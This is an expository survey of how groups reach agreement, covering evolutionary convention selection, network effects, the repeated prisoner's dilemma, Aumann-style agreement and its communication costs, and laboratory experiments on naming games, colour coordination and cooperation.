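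The waiting times depend heavily on the kind of mistake agents make. In the calculation for ten agents, a mistake that loses 9 points is as likely as one that loses 1. Under noisy best response, mistakes are rarer the more points they lose. In *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, Kreindler and Young (2011) consider this more natural, and they study large groups in which everyone responds to the whole population. In the game with payoffs of 2 and 1, if agents choose A 5 per cent of the time when nobody else does, they choose it 11 per cent of the time when a tenth of the group is on A, and 24 per cent when a fifth is. Each figure is higher than the share already on A, so the share keeps climbing, and half of a large group is on A after about 13 rounds. If the likelihood of a mistake did not depend on the points lost, a group of only 100 would wait 10^19 rounds.

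But a small gain in precision removes the effect. If agents choose A 4 per cent of the time at the outset instead of 5, the climb stalls with about 9 per cent of the group on A. The group then has to wait for a chance fluctuation to carry it past about 16 per cent, and in a very large group that practically never happens. Kreindler and Young prove that for any given advantage of A there is a critical level of noise, above which the wait has a limit that holds for groups of every size and below which it grows exponentially with the number of agents. When agents depart from a unanimous B more than about 12 per cent of the time, any better option wins a majority quickly, however slight its advantage. The same 12 per cent marks β = 1 in the matching game, where agents less precise than this cannot keep up a convention between equal options.

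### Neighbours

In all these groups, any agent can meet any other. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, studied agents who meet only a few others. Suppose the ten agents form a ring and each plays only with its two neighbours, with the same payoffs of 2 and 1. An agent with one neighbour on A and one on B gets 2 from choosing A and 1 from choosing B, so one neighbour on A is enough to make A the better choice. If two adjacent agents switch to A by mistake in the same round, each gives the other a reason to stay on A and gives its outer neighbour a reason to join. The block of agents on A then grows by one at each end every round.

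At an error rate of 5 per cent, two adjacent agents in a ring of ten slip together about once every 40 rounds, while the four simultaneous slips that the mixed group needs occur about once every 970. A larger ring switches sooner because it has more places where a block can start. In a ring of 100, an adjacent pair slips about every five rounds, and most of the ring is on A within about 20 rounds. Ellison concluded that history largely determines which convention people follow in large, uniformly mixed populations, whereas players who interact with small sets of neighbours may move to the risk-dominant option within a reasonable time.

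Averaging agents agreed slowly on a ring, but in about one round when everyone heard everyone. *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2012) points out that this order reverses when agents choose between two options instead of holding continuous opinions. An averaging agent moves only part of the way towards a neighbour, so an unusual opinion fades as it travels. An agent that must choose A or B switches completely, so a small block of A can spread at full strength if its members mostly meet one another.

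Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, worked out which networks behave like the ring. One of their examples is a square grid in which an agent adopts A if at least two of its four neighbours have. A block of A grows into a rectangle and stops, because each agent just outside has only one neighbour in the block. If one of these agents slips to A, the agents on either side of it have two neighbours on A, and the whole side fills in. Slips can also shrink a block, but once it exceeds a certain size it is more likely to grow than shrink. Physicists call this process nucleation.

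Montanari and Saberi prove that on networks of this kind, where all links are short, the time to switch from B to the better option, A, does not increase with the number of agents. On random networks, and on those with many long-distance links, this time grows exponentially unless A has a large enough advantage. The number of links matters less than where they go. In a random network, most links from a small cluster lead out of it, so its members mainly meet agents who still follow B. Networks with only a few long-distance links fall in between, since A spreads through most of the group and then stops at small, tightly knit regions.

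Long-distance links have the opposite effect on diseases, which need only one contact to spread. A convention can also spread through single contacts if its advantage is big enough. If each agent has four neighbours, for example, one neighbour using A is enough to make an agent switch from B when A pays more than three times as much.

Montanari and Saberi's results describe the limit in which mistakes become extremely rare. A single agent then takes a very long time to leave B, so the wait is enormous on every network, including those that count as fast. Kreindler and Young (2012), in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, kept the noise at a realistic level and looked for a condition that guarantees the switch to A on any network. The condition is that, at every level of adoption below half, the expected number of adopters rises even when they are arranged in the way least favourable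 to A.

The guarantee holds if agents choose A at least 5 per cent of the time when none of their neighbours does, and if A's payoff is at least 83 per cent higher than B's. If A's payoff is 150 per cent higher, a majority adopts A in fewer than 80 turns per agent on average. In Kreindler and Young's example, a new communication technology is twice as good as the old one. If people review their choice once a week, and at the start pick the best response nine times out of ten, the new technology spreads widely in less than seven months. These figures are upper limits, and well-clustered networks can switch sooner. *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, by Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, later proved another bound on the waiting time that does not depend on the network.

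In the game with payoffs of 2 and 1, the gain is 100 per cent, so at an error rate of 5 per cent the guarantee covers every network, including the fully mixed one. A mixed group of 100 needs 10^19 rounds when agents err at the same rate however much payoff they lose, so the wait depends on how agents err as well as on whom they meet. To predict how long a real group will stay on a poor convention, a researcher has to know whether its members become more willing to try an alternative as others try it.

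### What precision gains and costs

If ability means response precision, more able agents reach agreement sooner and stay in it longer. The figures below are for the game with two equally good names, and the last column is for a fully mixed group of 100.

| β | Share settling on the leading name | Rounds for a 55–45 lead to reach 90–10 | Rounds before the group drifts to the other name |
|---|---|---|---|
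| 1.5 | 93% | 7.5 | about 10^6 |
| 2 | 98% | 3.5 | about 10^15 |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 1.8 | about 10^57 |

Raising β from 1.5 to 4 helps the group settle on a name about six rounds sooner. It also makes the convention effectively permanent, whereas at 1.5 it lasts a million rounds. When the names are equally good, this permanence does no harm and makes each agent's behaviour easier to predict. But if the leading name became worse than the other, the higher β would keep the group using it.

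In the general pattern Auletta and colleagues describe, a group soon comes close to one of a few typical states, depending on where it started, and stays near it for a very long time. In a fully mixed group, the time until the starting point no longer matters begins to grow exponentially with the group's size at the same threshold where majorities begin to last. On a ring, the typical states are the two unanimous ones. If the options are equally good, the chance that the group ends up unanimous on one of them is close to the share of agents that started with it. If one option is better, it is very likely to win even if only a handful of agents start with it.

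Low β need not mean low intelligence. Kreindler and Young show that the same mathematics describes agents who never err but have different tastes, so that some prefer A. It also describes agents who experiment. In these models, a very able agent that deliberately tried the unpopular option one time in twenty would behave the same as a careless agent that chose it by mistake equally often. A group of such experimenters would find better conventions sooner than a group of agents that always chose the option with the highest payoff.

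All these agents are also short-sighted. They respond to what others are doing now, without considering where the group is heading or whether their own move might lead others to follow. An agent that could foresee the switch to A would have a reason to move before A gave it a higher immediate payoff, provided it expected enough others to do the same. Responding more precisely to the present state does not give an agent that expectation.

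### When interests conflict

Greater precision makes an agent that considers only the current round of the prisoner's dilemma defect more reliably. Cooperation needs agents who count later rounds. If a breach brings permanent defection, as in Nash's strategy, the weight d that they give each round relative to the one before has to be at least one half. This weight can reflect impatience as well as the chance that the game stops. The threshold is the gain from a breach divided by the gap between the temptation to defect and the payoff for mutual defection:

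(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

With a temptation of 9 points instead of 5, the requirement rises to (9 − 3)/(9 − 1), or three-quarters.

This condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Always defecting is also an equilibrium, at any d. So is taking turns, with one player defecting in odd rounds and the other in even rounds, if d is at least a quarter. Agreements can also be unfair. With d at 0.9, one player can defect in every third round while the other always cooperates. The first then averages 3.67 points a round and the second 2, which the second accepts because mutual defection would give only 1. The general result, called the *folk theorem*, is that when players care enough about the future, almost any division that gives each of them more than mutual defection can be an equilibrium. The players agree that they should have an arrangement but disagree about which one, and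 the payoffs alone don't determine which they reach.

Larger groups are also more vulnerable to mistakes. Suppose that everyone cooperates until someone defects, after which everyone defects forever. This threat deters deliberate cheating, but it also means that a single mistake ends cooperation. If each member defects by mistake in 1 per cent of rounds, two players can expect about 50 rounds before the first mistake, ten players about ten, and a hundred players fewer than two.

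A group can recover from mistakes if it punishes for a limited time. If the players defect for three rounds after a breach and then cooperate again, cooperation is worth keeping up when d + d² + d³ is at least 1, which requires d to be at least about 0.54. Shorter punishments work only if the players care more about the future, so with two rounds d must be at least about 0.62. One round is never enough, because losing 2 points in the next round matters less than gaining 2 points now.

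Punishment also depends on someone noticing the breach. If a breach is detected with probability q, and the others keep cooperating when it is not, permanent punishment sustains cooperation only if d is at least 1/(1 + q). That means d must be at least two-thirds when q is one half, and at least 0.91 when q is one in ten, as might happen in a crowd where it is hard to tell who held back. Players with a d of 0.9 therefore cannot sustain cooperation if they detect only a tenth of breaches, even though less patient players with a d of 0.7 can if they detect half.

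## Theory: how many messages perfect reasoners need

Agents who average move towards whatever others say, and agents who choose best responses react to what others are doing now. A better reasoner would ask what another agent must have seen to hold its opinion. In theory, the best possible reasoner of this kind is a *Bayesian* agent. It starts with a probability for every possible state of the world, called its *prior*, and discards the states that its evidence rules out. The resulting estimate is its *posterior*.

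Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) proved that if two perfect reasoners have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. As in Lewis's account of conventions, common knowledge means that both agents know the posteriors, both know that both know them, and so on without end. The result holds even if the agents have seen quite different evidence and neither knows what the other saw.

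The theorem covers agents whose estimates are already common knowledge. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed that agents can reach common knowledge by talking. They take turns stating their estimates, and each revises its own after hearing the other's. If the number of possible states is finite, they agree after a finite number of statements.

### A conversation about nine states

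In one example, there are nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9, and an event occurs only in states 3 and 4. Agent A can tell only whether the state is in {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} or {7,8,9}. Agent B can tell only whether it is in {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} or {9}. Each knows which sets the other can tell apart. The true state is 1, so A gives the event a probability of 1/3 and B gives it 1/2. A speaks first.

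| Statement | States it rules out | States left for a listener who knows only what A and B say |
|---|---|---|
| A: 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, where A would say 0 | 1 to 6 |
| B: 1/2 | 5 and 6, where B would say 0 | 1 to 4 |
| A: 1/3 | 4, where A would now say 1 | 1 to 3 |
| B: 1/3 | none | 1 to 3 |

A's second 1/3 gives B new information. At the start, A would have said 1/3 in state 4 as well, because it could not tell state 4 from 5 or 6. But after B's answer eliminated 5 and 6, A would have recognised state 4 and been certain of the event. By repeating 1/3, A tells B that the state is not 4, and B moves to 1/3.

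The conversation has to end in agreement. When A's estimate is common knowledge, the remaining states consist of whole blocks of A's information, and A's estimate is the same in each block. A's estimate must therefore equal the probability of the event across all the remaining states. The same is true of B's estimate. The two agents have the same prior and the same remaining states, so their estimates must be equal.

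Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that, for any number n, two agents can repeat conflicting estimates for n − 1 steps and then agree at the next step. A listener would think they were deadlocked, even though they were making progress throughout.

### Agreeing without sharing the evidence

The agents may settle on a worse estimate than they would have reached by describing what they saw. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the forum LessWrong gives the example of two people who each roll a fair die in private and want to know whether the numbers match. Whatever they rolled, each estimates the probability of a match at one in six. These estimates are already common knowledge, so stating them reveals nothing and the conversation ends. If either person named their number, the other would know whether the dice matched.

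Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare. If the dice are slightly uneven, with chances running from 16.4 to 17 per cent, each roll leads to a slightly different estimate, so others can infer the roll from a stated estimate. This requires agents to state and interpret their estimates to a tenth of a percentage point. Rounding to the nearest whole number would lose most of the information.

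Two agents who already agree can still learn from each other. In another of the review's examples, a coin lands on one side nine times in ten, and that side is equally likely to be heads or tails. Someone flips it twice, and each of two people sees one flip, chosen at random, without knowing which one the other saw. Both see heads, so both are 90 per cent sure that the coin favours heads. When one of them says so, the other learns that they both saw heads, possibly on different flips, and moves to 94 per cent. Agents who averaged their estimates would have stayed at 90 per cent.

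### How long the conversation lasts

Finite conversations can still be absurdly long. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), began with the conjecture that this explains why honest, rational people disagree, and ended up proving nearly the opposite. For two agents with a common prior to be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to exchange

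1/(δε²) messages.

Aaronson gives the example of two people estimating the probability that unchecked global warming will raise sea levels by at least 30 centimetres by 2100. They need at most 64 messages to bring their estimates within 1/4 of each other with probability 3/4, and at most 1,000 to bring them within 0.1 with probability 0.9. Halving the permitted gap quadruples the limit, but the limit does not depend on how much each person knows.

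The nine-state example shows why. The calculation squares the estimate that a speaker would give in each of the nine states and averages the squares. The result is 2/27 for A's opening statement, 3/27 for B's reply, and 4/27 for A's second statement. It stays at 4/27 for B's last statement, because the agents now agree. Each increase equals the average squared gap between one statement and the next. So every message adds more than δε² as long as the agents are more than ε apart with probability at least δ. The estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the average of their squares cannot exceed 1, and at most 1/(δε²) such increases can occur.

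Agents can agree without long, precise messages. Aaronson also considered agents who say only whether their estimate is "high", "medium" or "low" compared with that of an imaginary listener who has heard the whole conversation. These agents need at most 3,072/(δε²) messages, and Aaronson did not try to reduce the constant. The way agents talk can greatly change the number of messages they need. In specially constructed cases, stating estimates in turn takes almost 1/ε² messages, while two messages with deliberately added noise are enough.

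Agreement takes this little communication because the agents need only reach similar estimates, which they can do long before they know the answer. Agents who each hold n bits of information must exchange a number of bits proportional to n to compute a typical function of all of it, even to within a tenth. Agreeing exactly in every case can take as many as 2n bits.

With more than two agents, the network matters again. If N agents talk only to their neighbours, Aaronson's limit is proportional to Nd²/(δε²), where d is the number of links between the two agents furthest apart. Going from a ring of twenty agents to a ring of forty doubles both N and d, so the limit rises eightfold. The number of messages that averaging agents need also rises eightfold.

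### The cost of thinking

Agents that agree after few messages may still have to do a lot of computation. If a state of the world consists of 10,000 yes-or-no facts, a Bayesian agent needs a prior over 2^10,000 states and has to update it after every message. Aaronson therefore asked whether agents with limited computing power could imitate a conversation between perfect Bayesians so well that a judge with unlimited computing power, given both agents' knowledge and the transcript, could not tell the difference.

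Agents with limited computing power can reach agreement if each adds a little random noise to its messages. Without noise, an agent whose estimate was close to the border between two messages would need an exact estimate to know which one to send. The agents make their estimates by sampling possible states, and the number of samples does not depend on how much they know. But the number grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is about 260,000 in the sea-level example. Aaronson called the procedure impractical and expected that others could improve it.

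*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces Bayesian reasoning with a much weaker requirement. In its example, a doctor and a predictive model discuss a new patient every day and later learn the outcome. The model is *conversation-calibrated* if its predictions match the observed frequencies for every pair of estimates that the two give at a given point in the conversation. For example, on the days when the doctor said 40 per cent and the model then predicted 70, the predicted outcome must have occurred 70 per cent of the time. The doctor's estimates must meet the matching condition.

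Neither side needs a prior, and simple algorithms can make any existing model meet the condition. Over enough days, the two sides come within ε of each other in at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a share δ of the days, which matches Aaronson's limit. If they exchange only the treatment each thinks best, agreement means that each side considers the other's choice at most ε worse than its own, and the limit falls to 1/(εδ). With ε and δ both at 0.1, that is 100 rounds instead of 1,000.

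The agreed predictions are also more accurate than either side's first ones, and the improvement is larger after longer conversations. Collina and colleagues extended the result to larger groups, in which each member speaks no more often than in a pair. The approach requires a long record of similar cases with known outcomes, which a committee making a one-off decision does not have.

### Agents who start from different beliefs

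Economists who criticise Aumann's theorem have mostly objected to the common prior. Aaronson, following an argument by Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, replies by asking what made two people's priors differ. If the cause was their schooling or their friends, then they had the same prior before that influence and have had different experiences since. Tracing the causes further back leads to genes, and it is hard to see why anyone should trust an opinion that different genes would have reversed. The argument may be right about what people ought to believe, but it does not help them agree, because it treats their priors as evidence that neither of them could list.

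The cost of doing without a common prior is the subject of work by Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, considers N agents, some human and some artificial, who have to agree approximately on M objectives, such as honesty or privacy. In the worst case they must exchange at least on the order of

MN² log(1/ε) bits,

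however much computing power they have. Ten times as many agents need at least a hundred times as many bits.

Nayebi also gives a procedure that always succeeds, in which the agents first build a common prior and then talk as Aaronson's agents do. It takes at most on the order of

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages,

where D is the number of possible states. With twenty yes-or-no facts, D is about a million. In Aaronson's formula the amount of relevant knowledge made no difference, so the common prior was saving the agents a great deal of talk. Nayebi proves that for a broad class of procedures that build the prior in this way, a cost proportional to D is unavoidable. For other procedures, the gap between the two formulas is very wide, and the true cost for a realistic group could lie almost anywhere between them. An earlier version of the work, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025),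 also covers agents with limited computing power and noisy messages, whose costs grow exponentially.

### From shared beliefs to shared action

Agents who agree about the facts may still have to find a Nash equilibrium. In *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures*, Hart and Mansour (2007) studied how much communication this takes when each player knows only its own payoffs. For some games with n players and two actions each, any procedure that finds an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, or establishes that there is none, needs at least 2^n bits, as many as there are combinations of actions.

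The proof takes a known problem, finding out whether two arbitrary lists have an entry in common, and turns it into a game. It divides the players into two teams and gives each team a private list of combinations of actions. If the combination played is on a team's list, every member of that team gets the top payoff. If it is not, two members of the team play a game in which one wins if their actions match and the other wins if they differ, so one of them always wants to change. The players' choices are therefore stable only if the combination is on both lists. In the worst case, finding out whether the lists share an entry takes one bit of communication for every possible entry.

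| Players | Bits needed | Rounds, if each player sends one bit per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | at least 103 |
| 20 | about 1 million | at least 52,000 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | at least 36 million |

Hart and Mansour also constructed a probability distribution over games for which the average amount of communication needed is exponential, so the difficulty isn't limited to a few unusual games. It remains even when players can randomise their actions.

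Players need to communicate far less if they can follow a shared signal, as drivers follow a traffic light. A *correlated equilibrium* is a pattern of signals that each player does best to follow if the others do. Hart and Mansour show that the communication needed to reach one grows only polynomially with the number of players, although the payoff tables are just as large. Part of the reason may be that a correlated equilibrium, unlike a Nash equilibrium, solves a set of linear inequalities.

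Groups in the matching game avoid this problem for another reason. Every player knows that all the others want to match, so the players know which outcomes are equilibria and only have to settle on one.

Talking about actions can also be a poor way to share information. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies agents who repeatedly announce the action they expect to be best. These announcements can take arbitrarily many bits even in games that need little communication, and the value of the resulting agreement falls exponentially as the communication a game requires grows.

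### What intelligence cannot supply

All these minimums count the bits players must exchange, so they apply to players of any intelligence. A player can't work out another player's payoffs by thinking harder, and each additional player doubles the number of combinations.

More computing power does help with calculation, as it does with Aaronson's sampling. Even a player who knows everybody's payoffs can take a long time to work out a Nash equilibrium. In the mid-2000s, computer scientists proved that a fast general method for finding one would also solve every other problem in a large class called PPAD, many of which had long resisted fast solution. Understanding others better also saves messages. If B had taken A's second "1/3" for stubbornness, B would have stayed at 1/2, and the two would have needed some other way to agree.

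Deeper reasoning can even prevent coordination. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein described a game resembling the situation of two partners who want to launch a product together if the market is ready, which is less likely than not. A partner who launches alone loses more than she would gain from a joint launch. Only one partner learns whether the market is ready. If it is, her computer sends the other partner a message, his computer confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a small chance of being lost.

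A partner who hears nothing waits, because the market is probably not ready. If the informed partner gets no confirmation, she reasons that either her message or the reply was lost. Her message is more likely to be the lost one, since a reply could be lost only if her message had arrived. She concludes that he has probably heard nothing, so she waits too. The same reasoning applies after any number of confirmations, so perfect reasoners never launch. Partners who reason less thoroughly would probably launch after two or three confirmations, and would nearly always do so together.

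### Errors and lies

Agents can agree on something false. The probability 1 − δ in Aaronson's theorem is calculated from the agents' own prior, so the theorem shows only that they expect to agree. If that prior is badly wrong, the theorem guarantees neither agreement nor accuracy. Copies of one language model have nearly the same prior, including its mistakes.

The dice example shows that agents with a correct prior can still agree while missing an answer that their combined evidence would give them. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a condition that rules out such cases. Roughly, one agent's evidence must be less useful to someone who already has the other's. The die rolls fail this condition because each roll is useless without the other. When the condition holds, any conversation that ends in close agreement also brings both agents' estimates close to the one they would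 reach by pooling their evidence, and their estimates stay close to each other afterwards.

Observers cannot easily tell whether real people fall short of this ideal. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) proved in *Rational Dialogues* that any finite exchange of estimates could be the beginning of a rational conversation, provided that nobody claims certainty and is then contradicted. A long disagreement is therefore not proof of poor reasoning. A few rounds of agreement also do not prove that a question is settled, because two perfect reasoners could both say 1/4 twice and then both jump to 3/4.

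If Alice puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 90 per cent and Bob puts it at 5 per cent, they disagree sharply. Yet if Alice is perfectly rational and tells Bob her estimate, she should expect his next estimate to be, on average, 90 per cent. But Aaronson remarks that people seldom enter an argument expecting to convince the other side or to be convinced.

These results assume that agents report their beliefs honestly. In the nine-state example, suppose that A gains if B believes in the event. On its second turn, A could say 1 instead of 1/3. B would wrongly conclude that the state was 4 and become certain of the event. Greater intelligence would help A choose the lie and help B see A's motive sooner. But if B knows that A would say 1 in any state, the statement rules out no states, and B stays at 1/2 however long they talk.

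## Experiments with people

People in laboratory experiments behave a little like each of these theoretical agents. They respond to payoffs, make mistakes, and reason about one another for only a few steps. In most experiments on agreement, they cannot talk. Each player sits at a screen and chooses a colour, a name or a number, or moves a figure around a map. The researchers decide who can see whom, how much agreement pays, and how long the group has to reach it.

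### Thirty-six students and one colour

In *Behavioral dynamics and influence in networked coloring and consensus*, Judd, Kearns and Vorobeychik placed 36 students at the University of Pennsylvania in a network. Each student saw only the colours that neighbours were showing, and could switch among nine colours at any time. Each received two dollars if all 36 showed the same colour within three minutes, and nothing otherwise. The software shuffled the colours, so red on one screen might be blue on another. This prevented the students from using a rule such as "always pick red" to agree immediately in every later run.

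The group succeeded in 17 of 18 runs. At one extreme, the network was a chain of six cliques. The six members of each clique could all see one another, and a single link joined each clique to the next. In other runs the researchers replaced some of the links inside cliques with links to random members, keeping the total number of links the same. The students agreed sooner when the network had more of these long-distance links. In the clustered networks, each clique quickly settled on a colour, two or three colours survived, and the students spent most of the remaining time on contests between cliques. Golub and Jackson's theory of averaging also implies that whom people listen to matters more than how many links they have.

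A simulated player that picks whichever colour conflicts with the fewest neighbours produced roughly the same pattern, so the delay does not seem to depend on subtle reasoning by the students. The students also played the reverse game, in which each had to differ from every neighbour, and long-distance links made it harder.

In the same laboratory, Kearns, Judd and colleagues, in *Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks*, gave 36 students one minute per run to agree on one of two colours, red or blue. Some students earned more if everyone chose red and others if everyone chose blue, for instance $1.25 against $0.75, but nobody earned anything unless all 36 agreed. They agreed in 55 of 81 runs, and those runs took 43.9 seconds on average. In the other 26, time ran out.

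| Arrangement | Runs | Unanimous within a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal camps, links placed at random | 27 | 11 |
| Two equal camps, a few students with very many links | 27 | 20 |
| Best-connected students against everyone else | 27 | 24 |

In the last arrangement, the 6, 9 or 14 best-connected students earned more for one colour and all the others earned more for the other. All 24 unanimous runs ended on the minority's colour, so at least 22 of the 36 students received the smaller payment each time. The students in the minority did not have to know they were powerful, and they saw only their neighbours, most of whom began with the opposite colour.

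Where the camps were equal, the group agreed more often if most of a student's neighbours came from the opposing camp (14 of 18 runs) than if they were mostly allies or an even mix (17 of 36). Across all the networks, the group agreed most often when one side had a strong preference and the other a weak one (22 of 27 runs), compared with 19 when both were weak and 14 when both were strong. The side with the stronger preference got its colour in 18 of those 22 runs.

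Stubbornness was strongly correlated with earnings in this game. In the plain colour game, where nobody had a favourite, students who spent more time on a colour different from their neighbours' had less influence on the rest, with correlations of about −0.5. Holding out may help people when their interests conflict but achieve little otherwise. Each of the two experiments used one class of students in a single session, so the 81 runs did not come from 81 independent groups.

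In a later experiment of this kind, students had to buy their own links during the game. Only 41 per cent of runs ended in unanimity, so people who are good at reaching agreement within a network may not be good at building one.

### Settling on a name

The colour games paid for agreement across the whole group, but *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* did not. Players recruited online saw a photograph of a face and typed a name for it at the same time as a partner. They gained 50 cents if the names matched and lost 25 if they did not, then moved on to another partner. They did not know how many people were playing.

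The researchers compared three networks: a ring where each player met only the four nearest players, a random network where each met four random players, and a fully mixed group where anyone could meet anyone. After about four rounds, players on some of the rings were matching half the time, well ahead of the fully mixed groups. The rings then stalled. After 25 rounds their success rate was still below 75 per cent, and no name had ever spread to more than 45 per cent of the players. The random networks stalled in the same way. In every fully mixed group of 24, one name passed 60 per cent by round 12 and was used by everyone between rounds 20 and 22. A fully mixed group of 96 took about as many rounds to agree.

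The network with the most early success was not the fastest to reach overall agreement. When people repeatedly meet the same few partners, they can easily agree locally, and each neighbourhood then has a name that works.

Players on Ellison's ring abandoned a poor convention sooner than players in a mixed group because the better option could spread from a small block. In this experiment, every name earned the same reward, and a player on the border between two blocks had as many partners on one side as on the other, so neither name had an advantage there. The ring groups might have united if the games had lasted longer than about 30 rounds.

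A shared favourite name does not explain why the players converged, since they suggested more names than there were players in every trial. The results were the same when the researchers instead offered a fixed list of ten names, in a random order for each player.

### Overturning a name

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, used the same kind of game to measure critical mass. They placed 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. Players gained 10 cents for each match and lost 10 cents for each mismatch. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers' confederates, who were indistinguishable from ordinary players, all began entering a different name and stuck to it.

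The ten groups formed five pairs. In each pair, one group had a committed minority below 25 per cent and the other had one at or above it. The two minorities in one pair differed by one person. The old name survived in all five groups with the smaller minorities, where an average of 6 per cent of the ordinary players were using the new name by the last round. In the other five groups, most ordinary players adopted the new name. The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent and the smallest that succeeded was 25 per cent.

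The threshold can be explained by a simple rule in which each ordinary player enters whichever name came up most often in the last 12 encounters, and chooses at random if there is a tie. A rule of this kind predicted about 80 per cent of the players' choices. If 21 per cent of a large group is committed to a new name, about 1.5 per cent of the ordinary players will happen to meet it often enough to switch. This makes the new name slightly more common, so a few more switch, but the process stalls at about 2 per cent. With 25 per cent committed, about 3 per cent switch at first, and each wave is large enough to set off another until everyone has switched. In simulations, Centola and colleagues found the tipping point at 24.2 per cent.

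The 25 per cent tipping point depends on how many past encounters players take into account and how much the names are worth. In the simulations, it is about 40 per cent if players consider 100 encounters, because luck misleads them less often. It would be lower for players who remembered only four. If the new name paid twice as much as the old one, a committed minority of less than 10 per cent would be enough. Centola and colleagues warn that 25 per cent is not a universal value, and their theory does not imply that one exists.

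If memory counts as ability, these simulations imply that abler groups are better at keeping their conventions, good or bad. The experiment did not test this, because the researchers inferred a typical memory of 9 to 13 encounters from all the players' choices together and did not compare players with better and worse memories. The groups also played only about 45 rounds on average. In simulations that short, a minority of 25 to 30 per cent sometimes fails to overturn the convention, so a sharp threshold in ten small groups is partly luck.

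### Test scores and a guessing game

Before the game began, Gill and Prowse (2016), in *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, gave 780 students at the University of Arizona a half-hour Raven test, a set of visual puzzles widely used to measure reasoning. They classed the top half of each session as high-ability and the rest as low-ability, then formed groups of three, some all high, some all low and some mixed. Each student learned which half the other two came from.

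Each group of three played the same game ten times. Every player chose a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to 70 per cent of the group's average won six dollars. If all three choose 50, the target is 35, so each would have done better with a lower number. The same is true of every number above 0, so the only equilibrium is for all three to choose 0. But a player who works this out should not always choose 0. If the other two choose 40 and 50, choosing 0 makes the average 30 and the target 21, and the player who chose 40 wins.

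In the last two rounds, all three members chose 0 in 29 per cent of cases in the high-ability groups, 15 per cent in the mixed groups and 13 per cent in the low-ability groups. The high-ability groups therefore reached equilibrium more often within the ten rounds, though most of them still did not reach it. The mixed groups did only slightly better than the low-ability groups. A group reaches equilibrium only when its slowest member also chooses 0, and until then the others have reason to choose numbers above 0.

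To explain the gap, Gill and Prowse estimated how many steps ahead each player thought. A player at level 0 copies the previous round's average, say 40. A player at level 1 expects the others to do this and chooses 70 per cent of 40, or 28. A player at level 2 expects 28 and chooses about 20. Students with higher scores were at higher levels on average, and they moved up when their opponents were also high scorers. Low scorers did not adjust to their opponents. Over the whole game, high scorers earned about $4.60 less than they would have at the best possible level. Low scorers fell short by $5.75 in groups of low scorers and by $7.75 in mixed groups.

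In this game, players compete for one prize and move towards 0 because they try to undercut one another. The game shows how quickly people work out where a group is heading, but that skill does not help them choose among equally good names.

### Cooperation and slips

Agreement is harder to keep in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation and permanent defection are both equilibria. In *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) had 214 students in Heidelberg take a Raven test and return on a later day to play. Some sessions contained only students from the top half of the scores, some only students from the bottom half, and others a mix of the two. The researchers did not explain how they had formed the groups, and only one student guessed that intelligence was involved.

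After each round, a pair continued playing with probability 0.75. Otherwise, both players started a new match with new partners. A session lasted 45 minutes or 42 matches, whichever came first.

Test scores made no difference to whether a student cooperated in the first round, but a gap opened as the students learned. The high-scoring sessions improved fastest and came close to full cooperation at the start of each match, while the low-scoring sessions improved more slowly and settled at a lower rate. Over the first 20 matches, students in high-scoring sessions cooperated about 10 per cent more often than those in mixed sessions, and students in low-scoring sessions about 22 per cent less often. After those matches, the mixed sessions had caught up with the high-scoring ones, but the low-scoring sessions still lagged.

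Separating students by score led high scorers to agree fastest and low scorers to agree slowest. Average earnings were higher in the mixed sessions, because low scorers gained more from mixing than high scorers lost.

Proto and colleagues trace the gap to mistakes in carrying out a strategy. A student who follows Nash's strategy of permanent punishment has to remember whether the partner has defected and then press the matching button. Forgetting whether the partner has defected is an *error in transition*, which the researchers attribute mainly to working memory. Pressing the wrong button is an *error in action*, which they attribute to lack of care. Either mistake can look like a betrayal to the partner.

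In their model, people with higher scores make fewer such errors, and a population that makes more errors moves towards harsher strategies, especially always defecting. The strategies and error rates they estimated from the students' choices fit this account. High scorers were also harsher in mixed sessions, and less likely to return to cooperation after a partner had defected. Errors thus harm a group beyond the rounds in which they happen, because other players become less forgiving.

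How players interpret a mistake also seems to matter. Proto and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which players became more forgiving when they knew that the experimenter, not their partner, had caused the errors. Punishment might make a careless partner more careful, but it achieves nothing when the mistake was bad luck.

### Agreement through movement

In these games a player's only information was what others chose. In Coucke, Dorigo and colleagues' *Best-of-n decision making by human groups* (2026), players also had to find the largest of four circular sites in a virtual landscape, which was slightly larger than the others. The 263 students played in groups of 7 to 10. Each steered an identical vehicle and could communicate only by moving it. A group succeeded if everyone stood on the largest site within 100 seconds, and it earned more points the sooner it did so.

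The groups agreed on a site in 469 of 554 trials and chose the right one in 412. They were slower and less accurate when the sites were closer in size. A correct agreement took 36 seconds on average when students could see every site's size from a distance, and 73 seconds when they had to drive up to a site to judge its size.

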